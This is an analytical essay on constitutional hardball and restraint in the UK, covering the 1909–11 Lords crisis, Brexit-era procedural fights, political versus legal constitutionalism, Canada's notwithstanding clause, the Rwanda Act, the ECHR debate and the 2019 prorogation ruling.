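A party that expects never to lose office has no reason to fear retaliation. It can collect 5 in every round instead of falling to 1, so no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile. A party that expects never to regain office once it loses treats the current round as its last, so its δ is close to zero and it takes the 5 while it can. Fear of the other side also makes restraint harder to sustain. If keeping a hated rival out raises the payoff for hardball from 5 to 9, the δ needed for restraint rises to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 0.75.

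*Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, 2021) models parties that could legally tilt election rules in their own favour. It treats a constitution as an incomplete contract with gaps that a party could exploit, though fear of revenge can deter it. According to the abstract of an earlier draft on Election Law Blog, a party is more likely to entrench itself when the law gives parties unequal chances to target certain groups of voters and those groups divide sharply by party, because the threat of retaliation is then lopsided.

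The simple game also assumes that both sides recognise a breach. In practice, each usually says that the other started it. Under permanent retaliation, one misunderstanding would end restraint for ever. Real parties can forgive, but a milder punishment deters only parties that care more about the future. Mutual hardball is also stable once it begins, because a party that holds back alone gets 0 instead of 1. The parties may therefore need a new rule to escape it.

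### The crisis of 1909 to 1911

Britain acquired such a rule after its best-known episode of hardball. The Lords by convention left taxation to the Commons and had not rejected a government's budget for more than two centuries. In 1909 the Liberal chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed higher taxes on large incomes and new taxes on land to pay for old-age pensions and battleships. The Conservatives had lost the 1906 election badly but still had a large majority in the Lords, which they had used to block several Liberal bills. On 30 November 1909 the Lords rejected the budget by 350 votes to 75.

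The Lords had the legal power to reject the budget, and they denied breaking any rule. The Conservative leader in the Lords, Lord Lansdowne, moved that peers should not consent until the country had judged the budget. Conservatives also argued that the land taxes were social policy disguised as finance. The Commons responded by declaring in a resolution that the rejection breached the constitution.

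Retaliation was lopsided here too, because the Liberals could not hope to win a majority in the Lords and reject a Conservative budget in return. They turned instead to the royal prerogative, under which the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, could advise the king to create enough Liberal peers to outvote the Conservatives. Queen Anne had set a precedent by creating twelve peers to secure support for a peace treaty, and in 1832 the threat of new peers had got the Great Reform Act through the Lords.

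The Liberals lost their majority in the election of January 1910 and stayed in office with the support of Labour and the Irish nationalists. The Lords passed the budget in April. But the nationalists wanted to end the Lords' veto because it blocked self-government for Ireland, and the Liberals introduced a bill to end it. Private talks between the party leaders failed. In November the new king, George V, secretly promised to create enough new peers to pass the bill if the government won another election. The December result was almost identical to January's, and the government remained in office.

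Asquith revealed the promise in July 1911. He had a list of about 250 possible peers but never had to use it. On 10 August the Lords passed the Parliament Bill by 131 votes to 114. Most Conservative peers abstained, and 37 voted with the government.

Chafetz and Pozen would call this "displacement", in which law replaces a norm. Their example is the two-term limit that Americans added to their constitution after Franklin Roosevelt's third and fourth terms. The British statute went much further than the convention it replaced, which had protected only financial measures. The Act also ended the Lords' power to permanently block nearly every other public bill. By rejecting one budget, Conservative peers lost this broader power, which they might otherwise have kept for years.

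The Parliament Act 1911 did not restore forbearance. Irish Home Rule could now become law without the Lords' consent, so the Conservatives had lost their lawful means of blocking it. From 1912 their leader, Andrew Bonar Law, supported unlawful resistance by encouraging unionists in Ulster who were preparing to oppose Home Rule by force.

### A broken pair and a borrowed timetable

A smaller, more recent case involved "pairing", in which the whips may match an MP who cannot attend a vote with an absentee from the other side so that neither absence affects the result. On 17 July 2018 the Conservative chairman, Brandon Lewis, was paired with Jo Swinson, a Liberal Democrat on maternity leave. He stayed out of several votes that day but took part in two close ones on Brexit. The government called it an honest mistake, but press reports said the chief whip had told several MPs to break their pairs.

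If the reports were right, this was minor hardball. It broke an understanding between the parties to gain an advantage on a major issue. One extra vote did not change either result, but the episode damaged trust. In January 2019 the Labour MP Tulip Siddiq postponed a caesarean section and came to vote in a wheelchair because she no longer trusted pairing. Later that month the Commons let new parents appoint another MP to vote for them, so a formal rule again replaced a weakened understanding.

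In 2019 backbenchers stretched the rules. The Commons' standing orders usually give government business priority, which lets ministers decide what MPs debate. On 25 March MPs voted by 329 to 302 to set that rule aside for a day and hold their own votes on Brexit. They took control again in April and September to pass Acts requiring the prime minister to seek a delay. The April bill passed the Commons in one day, by a single vote. In September the Speaker, John Bercow, let MPs take over the timetable through an emergency debate, which normally did not lead to a binding decision.

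This fits Tushnet's definition, since the conduct was lawful, unusual and intended to win a very important contest. Its defenders could reply that the standing orders belong to the Commons, and that a government without a majority had a weak claim to control them. But Theresa May's government had survived a confidence vote in January, so MPs were directing its main policy without taking responsibility for governing. This is a serious objection, though MPs acted openly and any later majority could undo what they had done. The practice ended when Johnson won a majority of 80 that December.

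Ingham defines forbearance differently, as avoiding actions of uncertain legitimacy, meaning actions that comply with a democracy's basic rules without all citizens knowing that they do. Takeovers of the timetable fit this description well. When rules are spread across precedents and standing orders, many such actions are possible, and people can sincerely disagree about whether their opponents are cheating. Johnson's supporters could see his suspension of Parliament that autumn as a response to MPs who had broken the rules first.

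### Can hardball be justified?

Asquith's threat to create peers was also hardball, but few people today would want to give the Lords back their veto over budgets. Ziblatt told the Los Angeles Review of Books that democracy cannot succeed if people always stick to every current norm. Chafetz and Pozen point out that American norms have at times helped to entrench white supremacy. In *Constitutional Norms*, Postema therefore distinguishes norm "entrepreneurs", who break a norm in the hope of improving it, from "saboteurs", who want to destroy it or the system it belongs to.

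Motives are hard to prove, however, and almost every rule-breaker claims to be a reformer. A better test is whether the losers can still win next time. Asquith fought two elections during the dispute, and his Act shortened the maximum life of a Parliament from seven years to five. Callaghan's boundary vote does worse, because it kept out-of-date constituencies that helped the party in power. Shugerman (2019) draws a similar distinction in *Hardball vs. Beanball*, using "beanball", the baseball term for a pitch thrown at the batter's head, for fundamentally antidemocratic tactics.

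The accusation of hardball is often partisan as well. Fishkin and Pozen argue that both American parties have played hardball since the mid-1990s, but that Republicans have done so more often and more intensely. They concede that their own politics may affect what they notice, and that nobody can count hardball objectively because every example depends on a disputed reading of past practice. In *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much*, Bernstein (2018) agrees that Republican hardball has grown but doubts the imbalance, partly because he does not blame government shutdowns on Republicans alone. In *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball*, Fishkin and Pozen (2019) reply that both sides can engage in a practice without doing so equally. This is logically sound, but it does not prove their claim about Republicans. It does mean that two sides are not necessarily equally to blame just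 because both have broken a norm.

Pozen (2019) recommends a response that avoids the question of blame, which is to take the abused power away from politicians. *Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball* gives the example of having a neutral body draw electoral districts. Britain already had neutral boundary commissions in 1969, but MPs could reject their proposals. Parliament gave up that power in 2020, though a future majority could take it back with an ordinary Act.

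### Few vetoes or many?

A system with many vetoes gives parties more chances to use their legal powers against each other. In the United States, one party may hold the presidency while the other controls the Senate, so each can obstruct the other. The usual result is deadlock, such as an unfilled court seat or a government shutdown. An upper house with real power over money can also cause deadlock in a Westminster system, as Australia's Senate did when it blocked the budget in 1975.

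Vetoes can also protect a party that already holds them. *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies* (Helmke and Paine, 2022) describes how politicians can turn strong institutions against democracy. Orbán's two-thirds laws worked this way.

Hardball is probably less common where vetoes are few, because a government with a secure majority can usually get what it wants by passing a law. The British disputes of 2018 and 2019 both arose when no party had a majority in the Commons, and the crisis of 1909 began at a veto point that the government did not control. But a lack of disputes does not necessarily show restraint. In 2022 the government needed only an ordinary Act, the Elections Act, to change who could easily vote, by making voters in Great Britain show photo identification at polling stations. Ministers said this would prevent fraud. Jacob Rees-Mogg, who had been a minister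 when the Act passed, later suggested that it was an attempt at gerrymandering that had backfired by turning away elderly Conservatives.

A British opposition also has to wait longer to retaliate. It may have to win an election first if the government has a secure majority, whereas American parties can often respond within weeks. The threat of retaliation therefore deters a British government only if it believes it could lose that election. Having many vetoes makes hardball more frequent and governing harder, but a single determined majority can probably do more harm where there are few vetoes, especially if it starts by changing the election rules.

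## Should politics or the courts restrain a government?

A party that expects to keep winning has little reason to fear retaliation, so some constitutional lawyers want judges to restrain it. Their view, legal constitutionalism, makes courts that apply higher legal principles the main restraint on government. Political constitutionalism gives that role to elections and Parliament. The political view has the better argument on questions of value that divide a country, as long as the legislature really debates them. It is weaker when a government uses its majority to keep its own actions out of court or to settle a question of fact by vote. The UK, New Zealand and Canada have each chosen a compromise in which judges test statutes against a list of rights but the legislature can usually have the last word.

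### The case for letting MPs decide

The phrase "the political constitution" comes from a lecture that J. A. G. Griffith, a law professor at the London School of Economics, published in 1979. Griffith thought that conflict between people's interests and beliefs was permanent, and that what lawyers call rights are political claims that some people make and others resist. A bill of rights passes the decision to judges, whom voters cannot remove, without ending the conflict. Richard Johnson, in *Strengthening the Political Constitution*, quotes Griffith's conclusion that "law is not and cannot be a substitute for politics".

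Griffith said less about why the majority's view of a right should prevail. The Australian legal scholar Jeffrey Goldsworthy set out an argument for this at the launch of the Judicial Power Project, which the think tank Policy Exchange created to oppose the growth of judges' powers:

1. A list of rights has to use abstract terms, such as free speech or equality before the law.
2. No abstract right is absolute. Free speech gives way to laws on defamation, privacy and national security.
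3. Nobody can settle in advance how much a right should weigh against other rights and interests in every case.
4. Whoever enforces the list therefore decides a large number of disputed questions of public policy.
5. When people disagree about such questions, the fairest procedure is an open debate and then a vote in which each person's opinion counts equally.

The last step draws on the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who values legislatures partly for their size, because several hundred members can bring in opinions that a few judges would miss. As Goldsworthy points out, judges who disagree also decide by majority vote, but only they can vote.

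An obvious objection to relying on politics is that a majority may vote away a minority's rights. Waldron replies that courts make mistakes about rights too, and that the people who lose a vote about rights are not always the people whose rights are at stake. The political theorist Richard Bellamy adds that a party must build its majority from many minorities and may need any of them at the next election. This protects groups that some party wants to win over, but it did not help the women whose pay claims New Zealand's Parliament cancelled in 2025, because all three governing parties were willing to do without their support.

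Adam Tomkins, a constitutional lawyer, put more weight on ministers having to explain themselves to Parliament between elections. He also thought English judges had a poor record of protecting liberty against the government. But he saw that party loyalty stops MPs from holding ministers to account, and he wanted to weaken that loyalty.

### Does the House of Commons meet Waldron's conditions?

Waldron never claimed that his argument held everywhere. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he limited it to societies that meet four conditions:

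- Democratic institutions are in reasonably good working order, including a legislature elected by all adults.
- The courts are also in good order, and judges are independent and unelected.
- Most people and most officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
- People who share that commitment still disagree, in good faith, about what rights require.

He was also arguing only against courts that can strike down a statute or refuse to apply it. If one of his conditions isn't met, his argument no longer rules out such courts, though they might still be a bad idea. Goldsworthy makes a similar concession for countries with widespread corruption, authoritarian politics or bitter ethnic conflict.

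Executive control of the Commons puts the first condition in doubt. If the whips settle the result before the debate starts, a few ministers have made the decision and the size of the legislature adds nothing. Voters also had unequal influence over who those ministers were in 2024, since Labour won nearly two-thirds of the seats with a third of the votes. Defenders can answer that Waldron asks only for reasonably good order. Voters know that parties vote together, and a party needs its MPs' votes to keep its promises.

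Both sides can find support in recent bills. MPs of every party argued over assisted dying for more than a year and voted as they chose, which is close to what Waldron had in mind. By contrast, almost nobody defended the 2003 clause that would have kept asylum decisions out of the courts, yet the Commons passed it. The condition seems to hold when ministers leave MPs free to decide, but not when a government is protecting its own powers. Waldron shared some of this worry, and in a 2008 lecture in Auckland, *Parliamentary Recklessness*, he criticised New Zealand's single chamber for passing laws too hastily.

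If a legislature debates badly, Goldsworthy would reform it before giving its work to judges. This is sensible, but any reform needs the support of the government and would reduce that government's control over Parliament.

### Could a court refuse to apply an Act?

Legal constitutionalists begin by asking where Parliament's authority comes from. Sir John Laws, later an appeal judge, argued in the 1990s that Parliament could not have given itself supreme power by passing an Act, because the Act would have force only if Parliament already had that power. He argued that Parliament's power must therefore rest on a higher principle, which he thought also protected democracy and basic rights.

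The legal philosopher T. R. S. Allan argues that judges obey statutes on moral grounds, because a democratic legislature deserves respect and people need settled laws to live by. Judges should therefore read every Act in a way that fits those ideals. An Act that destroyed them, for example by punishing a named group without trial, would remove the reason to obey it, so Allan thinks a court should not treat it as law.

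Three of the nine judges in *Jackson*, the 2005 hunting case, also suggested that parliamentary sovereignty might have limits. Lord Steyn thought that judges had created the principle and might have to qualify it if Parliament tried to abolish judicial review, the courts' power to check that the government acts lawfully. *The Changing Concepts of the Constitution* (Schwartz, 2022) quotes his remark that judges had established the principle on "a different hypothesis of constitutionalism". Lord Hope said that sovereignty was no longer absolute. Baroness Hale thought that courts might reject an attempt to put government action affecting individual rights beyond all scrutiny. The decision did not depend on these remarks, so they do not bind later courts.

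Lord Bingham, who presided in *Jackson*, later rejected the idea, writing that judges had not established parliamentary sovereignty alone and could not change it alone. Goldsworthy's history supports him by tracing Parliament's supremacy to political and sometimes violent struggles that ended in the seventeenth century. Laws's puzzle also applies to his own side, because a court cannot create its own authority by issuing a judgment any more than Parliament can by passing an Act. Both depend on other officials accepting what they do, so if judges refused to apply an Act, the result would depend on whether ministers, the police and civil servants followed the court or the government.

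Politicians' language has moved some way towards the legal view. Schwartz trained a machine-learning model on a large collection of parliamentary debates to measure how closely speakers associated different ideas with the word "constitution". He found that parliamentary sovereignty had become less central to the word's meaning. The method measures how MPs and peers use words, so it cannot predict what a judge would do with an extreme Act.

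### Clauses that shut out the courts

British judges defend their role by interpreting statutes narrowly. The best recent example is the *Privacy International* case of 2019. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about the intelligence services, and the statute that governed it barred any court challenge to its decisions, even those about its own jurisdiction. Privacy International, a campaign group, wanted to challenge a tribunal ruling on warrants for hacking computers.

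The Supreme Court voted four to three to let the challenge go ahead. The majority held that the clause did not protect a decision that rested on a mistake of law. The dissenting judges thought that Parliament had meant to exclude the ordinary courts. Lord Carnwath, with the support of two colleagues, went further and suggested that courts should decide how far any such clause takes effect, however clear its wording. That suggestion was not needed to decide the case, so, like the remarks in *Jackson*, it is not binding.

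Three years later Parliament excluded most challenges to one kind of immigration and benefits ruling. It used plainer words and left narrow exceptions for cases such as serious unfairness, and the Court of Appeal accepted the clause in 2023. Judges still give way to clear language, at least when some review survives. Because they demand that clarity, ministers who want to escape the courts have to say so openly and defend it politically, which the Blair government found it could not do in 2003.

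### Leaving the last word to the legislature

Between the two theories lie systems in which judges give an opinion on rights and the legislature decides what to do about it.

| | UK: Human Rights Act 1998 | New Zealand: Bill of Rights Act 1990 | Canada: Charter of Rights and Freedoms, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do courts read statutes? | In line with rights "so far as it is possible" | In line with rights if the words can bear that meaning | In line with rights if the words are ambiguous |
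| What if a statute still infringes a right? | Senior courts may declare it incompatible, but it stays in force | Senior courts may declare it inconsistent, but it stays in force | Courts can strike it down |
| How does the legislature prevail? | By leaving the law alone | By leaving it alone, after the government has given Parliament a response | By invoking section 33, the "notwithstanding clause", for up to five years at a time |
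| Can an ordinary majority repeal the scheme? | Yes | Yes | No |

British courts' power to interpret laws is stronger than it looks. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the highest court, read a law on tenants who lived together "as husband and wife" to include same-sex couples. Goldsworthy notes that British judges may in effect add or remove words even when the result is not what Parliament intended, and that Australia's High Court has refused to accept such a power.

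Declarations have also changed the law more often than their legal force would suggest. When Goldsworthy spoke, he understood that Parliament had left only one unanswered. The best-known refusal concerns prisoners, most of whom still cannot vote despite a declaration in 2007. Goldsworthy worries that a court whose advice politicians nearly always take is not very different from one that can strike down laws, though he blames the politicians for that. According to Schwartz, Bellamy sees the Act more favourably because it makes Parliament examine how bills affect rights, and because a declaration prompts it to think again. Someone who wins a declaration can also go on to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgments bind the UK in international law, so ministers may often be giving way to that prospect rather than to the British judges.

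No court in New Zealand can strike down an Act of Parliament. In November 2022 the Supreme Court declared that a minimum voting age of 18 was inconsistent with the right to freedom from age discrimination. The next year the Labour government introduced a bill to lower the age to 16 for local elections only, and the coalition that followed withdrew it. A political constitutionalist would be content with this because elected politicians made the final decision on a question that judges had raised and on which people reasonably disagree.

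### Quebec's secularism law

Canada's arrangement has the most demanding formal requirements. A legislature that wants to keep a law in spite of the Charter must say so in the law itself and repeat the decision every five years, so an election normally comes between one use and the next. The federal government accepted the clause that allows this in the early 1980s to reassure provinces that feared federal judges would have too much power, according to The New Indian Express' *Canada's top court largely upholds Quebec's secularism law*.

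For many years Canadian governments hesitated to use the notwithstanding clause because they expected it to hurt them politically, the law professor Louis-Philippe Lampron explains in CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause*. They have since become less hesitant. Quebec invoked the clause in 2019 to protect Bill 21, which bans teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work, before any court had considered the law. Saskatchewan, Alberta and Ontario have also used it, on subjects from transgender young people to election advertising, CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) reports. Political pressure can still restrain governments, as it did when Ontario repealed one protected law in 2022 after a public outcry.

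On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of Bill 21. Seven judges wrote four sets of reasons, and Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's analysis, shows how they divided:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did Quebec invoke section 33 validly? | Yes, 7–0 |
| Does section 33 have limits beyond its formal requirements? | Three judges said no, three said yes and one did not decide |
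| Can a court declare that a protected law infringes rights? | Yes, 4–3 |
| Should the court make a declaration about Bill 21? | No, 4–3 |
| Does the Charter's guarantee of sex equality defeat Bill 21? | No, 4–3 |
| Can Quebec require members of its legislature to uncover their faces? | No, 7–0 |

A majority held that Bill 21 infringed Charter rights, but the court made no formal declaration of this. Three judges thought that no court could make one, and three would have made one here. Justice Martin agreed with the second group that courts had the power, but she wanted to strike down the ban on symbols because it discriminated against Muslim women, so she thought a declaration unnecessary.

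How far a province can go is still open. CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) attributes to the majority Chief Justice Wagner's statement that a legislature needs no substantive justification for using the notwithstanding clause, but by Torys' count only three judges joined that statement. Three others held that a legislature could not use the clause to extinguish a right permanently. The federal government had similarly argued that repeated use amounts to "indirectly amending the Constitution" (Global News' *Fraser says request for limits on notwithstanding clause not just about Quebec* (2025)). The question may return in 2029, when Quebec must renew the override or let it lapse. The Parti Québécois, which won the province's election this autumn, has promised wider restrictions on religious symbols.

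The ruling lets courts inform voters without overruling them, much as British judges can. How much this protects a religious minority depends on whether other voters object.

### Can Parliament vote a country safe?

The Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024 tested both theories harder than any other recent British statute. The Conservative government wanted to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would decide their claims and let successful applicants stay. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that this was unlawful because there was a real risk that Rwanda would wrongly return refugees to countries where they faced persecution. The judges relied on evidence from the UN refugee agency, including evidence that Rwanda had failed to honour a similar agreement with Israel.

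In December the government signed a treaty in which Rwanda promised not to return anyone, and introduced a bill declaring Rwanda safe. The resulting Act required ministers, officials and courts to treat Rwanda "conclusively" as safe. Courts could not hear evidence that Rwanda would break its promise, though people could still argue that Rwanda was unsafe for them because of their own circumstances. The Act also stopped parts of the Human Rights Act from applying to these cases and let a minister decide whether to obey an interim order from the Strasbourg court.

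The court had ruled on the evidence before the treaty existed, and had accepted that Rwanda might fix the problems, so ministers could reasonably deny that Parliament had simply contradicted the judges. But the Act gave nobody a way to check whether Rwanda had fixed them. If Rwanda had broken the treaty the following year, courts would still have had to treat it as safe until Parliament changed the law.

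Waldron's argument gives little support to such an Act. He defends voting as a fair way to settle disagreements about what rights people should have, whereas the Rwanda dispute was largely about how officials in another country would behave. A court that hears witnesses is better placed to judge that than a few hundred MPs voting with their parties. Deciding how much risk is acceptable does involve values, but the Act stated that Rwanda was safe rather than asking MPs to accept a risk. The people it affected also had no vote, so they did not share in the equality that justifies majority decisions. Goldsworthy himself calls asylum seekers arriving by boat "a paradigm case of a vulnerable and unpopular minority".

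Lord Hope, one of the three judges who had questioned parliamentary sovereignty in *Jackson*, had by then retired from the bench and was sitting in the House of Lords. He proposed that Rwanda should count as safe only once it had put the treaty into practice, and only while it kept to the treaty's terms. Peers backed the proposal several times, but the Commons rejected it each time, and peers gave way in April 2024.

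No court ruled on whether the Act went too far. It probably fell short of the extreme case the judges in *Jackson* imagined, because it left some access to the courts. Labour won the election that July and cancelled the scheme before any forced removals. Parliament later repealed the Act. Political constitutionalists can count this as a success for elections, but it also depended on timing. Rishi Sunak could have waited until January 2025 to hold the election, and people might have been removed by then.

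### The argument over the European Convention

By late 2026 the main British dispute was over the European Convention on Human Rights. Labour wants to stay in the Convention but change how British judges apply it. The Immigration and Asylum Bill, which the Commons passed in November, addresses Article 8, the right to private and family life. According to *UK to open new refugee routes as ministers unveil asylum overhaul* (Biçer, 2026), the bill would limit "family" to immediate relatives except in exceptional circumstances and make it harder for foreign offenders to resist deportation. Amnesty International objects that it would also move appeals to a body controlled by the Home Office, without legally qualified judges. Rowe (2026), in *Requalifying Article 8*, calls the bill the third government attempt to change how judges apply the article, after attempts in 2012 and 2014, which suggests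 that the first two did not satisfy ministers.

Ministers have also looked for support abroad. In May all 46 members of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, adopted a declaration on migration. The UK government had said the declaration would provide "an updated interpretation" of two articles (Solicitors Journal, *The Chișinău Political Declaration*). It is not legally binding (Needleman 2026, *The Chișinău Declaration*), so the Strasbourg judges are free to give it little weight.

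The Conservatives and Reform UK want to leave the European Convention on Human Rights altogether. Adelmant, Çalı and colleagues (2025), in *Examining 10 Reasons to Stay in the ECHR*, describe this as a step no democracy has taken. MPs defeated Nigel Farage's motion for a withdrawal bill in October 2025. A Conservative backbencher has since introduced the *European Convention on Human Rights (Notification of Withdrawal) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), which would let the prime minister give formal notice. In the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland, the UK promised to make the Convention enforceable in the courts there. Chris Bryant, the Northern Ireland secretary, told Labour's conference in September that those who want to leave had "clearly never read" the agreement, according to Self's *Chris Bryant* (2026). Supporters of withdrawal deny that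 it obliges the whole country to remain a member of the Convention.

Leaving the Convention would not by itself repeal the Human Rights Act, and British judges could still declare statutes incompatible with the rights it lists. But nobody could take a new case to Strasbourg once withdrawal took effect, so a government would find it easier to ignore a declaration. The remaining pressure would have to come from voters and MPs. On 27 November the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, announced that every Conservative candidate at the next election, including sitting MPs, must sign a pledge to support withdrawal (Self's *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR* (2026)). She said voters needed to know what they would get. If her party won, the pledge would leave few government MPs willing to vote against withdrawal.

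## What did the courts decide when Parliament was suspended in 2019?

In September 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Boris Johnson had acted unlawfully when he advised the Queen to suspend Parliament for five weeks, and that the suspension had no legal effect. Hale and Reed (2019) gave the unanimous judgment of the eleven judges in *R (on the application of Miller) v The Prime Minister*. The court was reviewing a prime minister's decision rather than an Act of Parliament, and it intervened to protect Parliament. Critics say it turned a political understanding into law. Johnson had no majority in the Commons at the time, and the ruling would do much less to restrain a government that has one.

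### Three ways to stop Parliament sitting

The legal term for suspending Parliament is prorogation, which ends a session. It differs from a recess, which is a break within a session, and from dissolution, which ends a Parliament.

| | Prorogation | Recess | Dissolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The monarch, on the prime minister's advice | Each house, by passing a motion | The monarch, at the prime minister's request |
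| Can committees meet and MPs send ministers written questions? | No | Yes | No |
| What happens to unfinished bills? | Most fall, but some can carry over | They wait | They fall |
| What comes next? | A new session, which opens with a speech setting out the government's plans | The same session | A general election |

Ministers stay in office during a prorogation and can still make delegated legislation. They cannot pass an Act or obtain approval for more spending.

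The rules on dissolution were different in 2019, when the Fixed-term Parliaments Act was in force. An early election needed either the votes of two-thirds of MPs or a vote of no confidence after which no government won MPs' confidence within 14 days. Johnson twice failed to get MPs to approve an election that September.

### From the advice to the ruling

The UK was due to leave the European Union on 31 October 2019, with or without an agreement. MPs had rejected Theresa May's agreement three times, but most of them opposed leaving without one. Johnson, who replaced her in July, believed the EU would offer better terms only if it thought the UK might leave without an agreement.

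On 15 August Johnson's director of legislative affairs, Nikki da Costa, recommended a prorogation of up to 34 days. She noted that the session was the longest on record and that few bills remained. Since MPs usually took about three weeks off for the party conferences, she calculated that they would lose no more than seven sitting days. Johnson ticked "Yes" and added a note calling the September sitting "a rigmarole" meant to show the public that MPs were earning their pay.

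| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | More than 70 MPs and peers go to court in Scotland to prevent a prorogation |
| 28 August | The Queen orders the prorogation on Johnson's advice, and the campaigner Gina Miller sues in London |
| 4 September | A Scottish judge rejects the MPs' case |
| 6 September | The English court rejects Miller's case |
| 9 September | The Act requiring Johnson to seek a delay to Brexit receives royal assent |
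| 10 September | The prorogation begins in the early hours |
| 11 September | The Scottish appeal court rules the prorogation unlawful |
| 24 September | The Supreme Court agrees that it was unlawful |
| 14 October | Planned start of the new session |
| 31 October | Brexit deadline |

### The English and Scottish courts disagree

Burnett, Etherton and Sharp (2019), three of the most senior judges in England, held in *Miller, R (On the Application Of) v The Prime Minister* that Miller's case was not "justiciable", meaning that it was not a question for a court. They could find no legal standard for how long ministers should spend preparing a new programme, or how much time Parliament needs to hold them to account. MPs had also just taken an Act from introduction to royal assent in six days, which weakened the claim that the prorogation left them no time to legislate.

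No statute or convention limited how long a prorogation could last, and one in 1930 had lasted more than twelve weeks. Governments had also used the power for political advantage. In 1948 Clement Attlee's Labour government arranged an extra session of about six weeks to speed up the bill that became the Parliament Act 1949, because the rules then required the Commons to pass it in three sessions. The judges concluded that even if Johnson had wanted the prorogation to help his Brexit policy, a court could not intervene.

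The Scottish appeal court, the Inner House, took the opposite view. Carloway (2019), in *Opinion of Lord Carloway*, identified two main questions: whether a court could review a prorogation that a government had allegedly sought for an improper motive, and whether the MPs had proved that motive. All three judges answered yes to both. Lord Brodie accepted that "procedural manoeuvres are the stuff of politics", but thought this one was too blatantly designed to frustrate Parliament at a critical time (quoted in IISTL, *England 1 Scotland 1. Brexit prorogation in the courts*, 2019).

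### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The government argued that because Johnson was accountable to Parliament for his advice, he was not accountable to judges for it. Hale and Reed replied that a minister can be accountable to both. They added that MPs cannot question a prime minister while Parliament is prorogued, and that he may already have achieved his aim by the time they return.

The Supreme Court justices distinguished the extent of a prerogative power from the way a minister uses it. Some uses raise political questions that courts should not decide. But courts have ruled on the limits of the Crown's powers since at least 1611, when judges held that the king could not change the law by proclamation. If the power to prorogue Parliament had a legal limit, it was for the courts to decide whether Johnson had exceeded it.

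No document sets out the limits of a prerogative power, so the judges looked for them in two constitutional principles. The first, parliamentary sovereignty, would mean little if ministers could stop Parliament from legislating for as long as they liked. The second, parliamentary accountability, requires ministers to explain and defend their actions, and a longer prorogation leaves more of those actions unscrutinised. The government's lawyers argued, much as Dicey had, that ministers would eventually need Parliament to provide money and maintain the army. The court found this "scant reassurance", since a government can do a great deal before its money runs out.

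The judges concluded from these principles that a prorogation is unlawful if it has the effect of "frustrating or preventing, without reasonable justification", Parliament's work of making laws and supervising the government. A court should step in only if the effect is serious enough. The judges adapted this test from cases on powers that ministers hold under statute, including a 2017 ruling that struck down high fees for employment tribunals.

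Johnson's prorogation had such an effect. It took up five of the eight weeks between the end of the summer recess and the Brexit deadline. Da Costa had counted most of that time as a conference break, but MPs might have cancelled or shortened the break. Even during a recess, they could still have submitted questions and held committee hearings.

The remaining question was whether the prorogation was justified. The judges accepted that prime ministers need considerable latitude, and that the wish to start a new session normally justifies a short prorogation. But they found no explanation for why this one had to last five weeks. Sir John Major, a former Conservative prime minister, gave evidence that preparing the speech that opens a session usually takes four to six days. Da Costa's memo did not discuss how much time Parliament would need to approve a withdrawal agreement or examine the delegated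 legislation for Brexit, and it made little distinction between recess and prorogation.

Johnson's advice was therefore outside his powers and had no legal effect. The Queen's order depended on that advice, so it was void as well. The court said it was as if the officials who carried out the ceremony had walked in with "a blank piece of paper". The government objected that the Bill of Rights of 1688 forbids courts to question "proceedings in Parliament". The judges answered that prorogation is not such a proceeding, because it is imposed on Parliament from outside and members cannot debate or vote on it.

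Both houses met the next day. One Act had received royal assent during the void ceremony and had to receive it again.

The Scottish judges had decided what Johnson's motive was. The Supreme Court left that question open and instead considered the effect of the prorogation and the government's reasons for it. Judges who rely on motive have to work out what a politician was really thinking, and a careful prime minister can leave little evidence of it. But under the Supreme Court's test, a government that gives no reasons, or poor ones, can lose even if it acted in good faith.

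### Five days or three months?

A five-day prorogation between sessions would easily pass the test because it has little effect on Parliament's work, and the need to prepare a new session is enough to justify it. Johnson prorogued Parliament again on 8 October 2019 and opened the new session six days later.

A three-month prorogation during normal sitting time would almost certainly fail in court if the only reason was to prepare a new programme. MPs could not question ministers or pass a bill during that time, while ministers could go on making delegated legislation. Major estimated that the preparation takes four to six days, which would account for very little of the three months.

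The answer might be different if the three months fell mostly in summer, as they did in 1930, or if an emergency made it dangerous for MPs to meet. The judges set no maximum number of days, so it could be hard to predict whether a prorogation of two or three weeks would be lawful. That would depend on what Parliament was about to do and how convincing the government's explanation was.

### Did the court enforce a convention?

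The legal philosopher John Finnis argued that ministers' accountability to Parliament rests on convention, and that the judges had turned it into law. Burnett and colleagues note that his writings had started the debate about proroguing Parliament before Brexit. In his view, parliamentary sovereignty means that Acts of Parliament are the highest law, not that Parliament has a legal right to sit when ministers want it closed. He also thought the judges had evaded the Bill of Rights, itself an Act of Parliament, while claiming to defend Parliament's sovereignty.

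Richard Ekins, who has headed Policy Exchange's Judicial Power Project, argued that Parliament could protect itself. MPs had several days in September to pass a law against the prorogation or bring down the government. Martin Loughlin, a public lawyer at the London School of Economics, wrote his criticism as the ruling of an imaginary Constitutional Council on an appeal from the Supreme Court. He objected to judges deriving rules from abstract principles when the British constitution had grown out of political practice.

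Defenders of the ruling say the court used an old method to reach a new result. The Oxford lawyer Paul Craig pointed out that courts had long used constitutional principles to decide how far the prerogative extends, and that parliamentary sovereignty would mean little if the government could stop Parliament from meeting. Mark Elliott, a Cambridge lawyer, had argued before the ruling that the scope of a prerogative power is a legal question. Administrative Law Matters' *The Progogation Litigation* (2019) found that argument persuasive and preferred the Scottish judges' view of justiciability to the English one. It found the Scottish court's reasoning for holding that Johnson had acted unlawfully less convincing.

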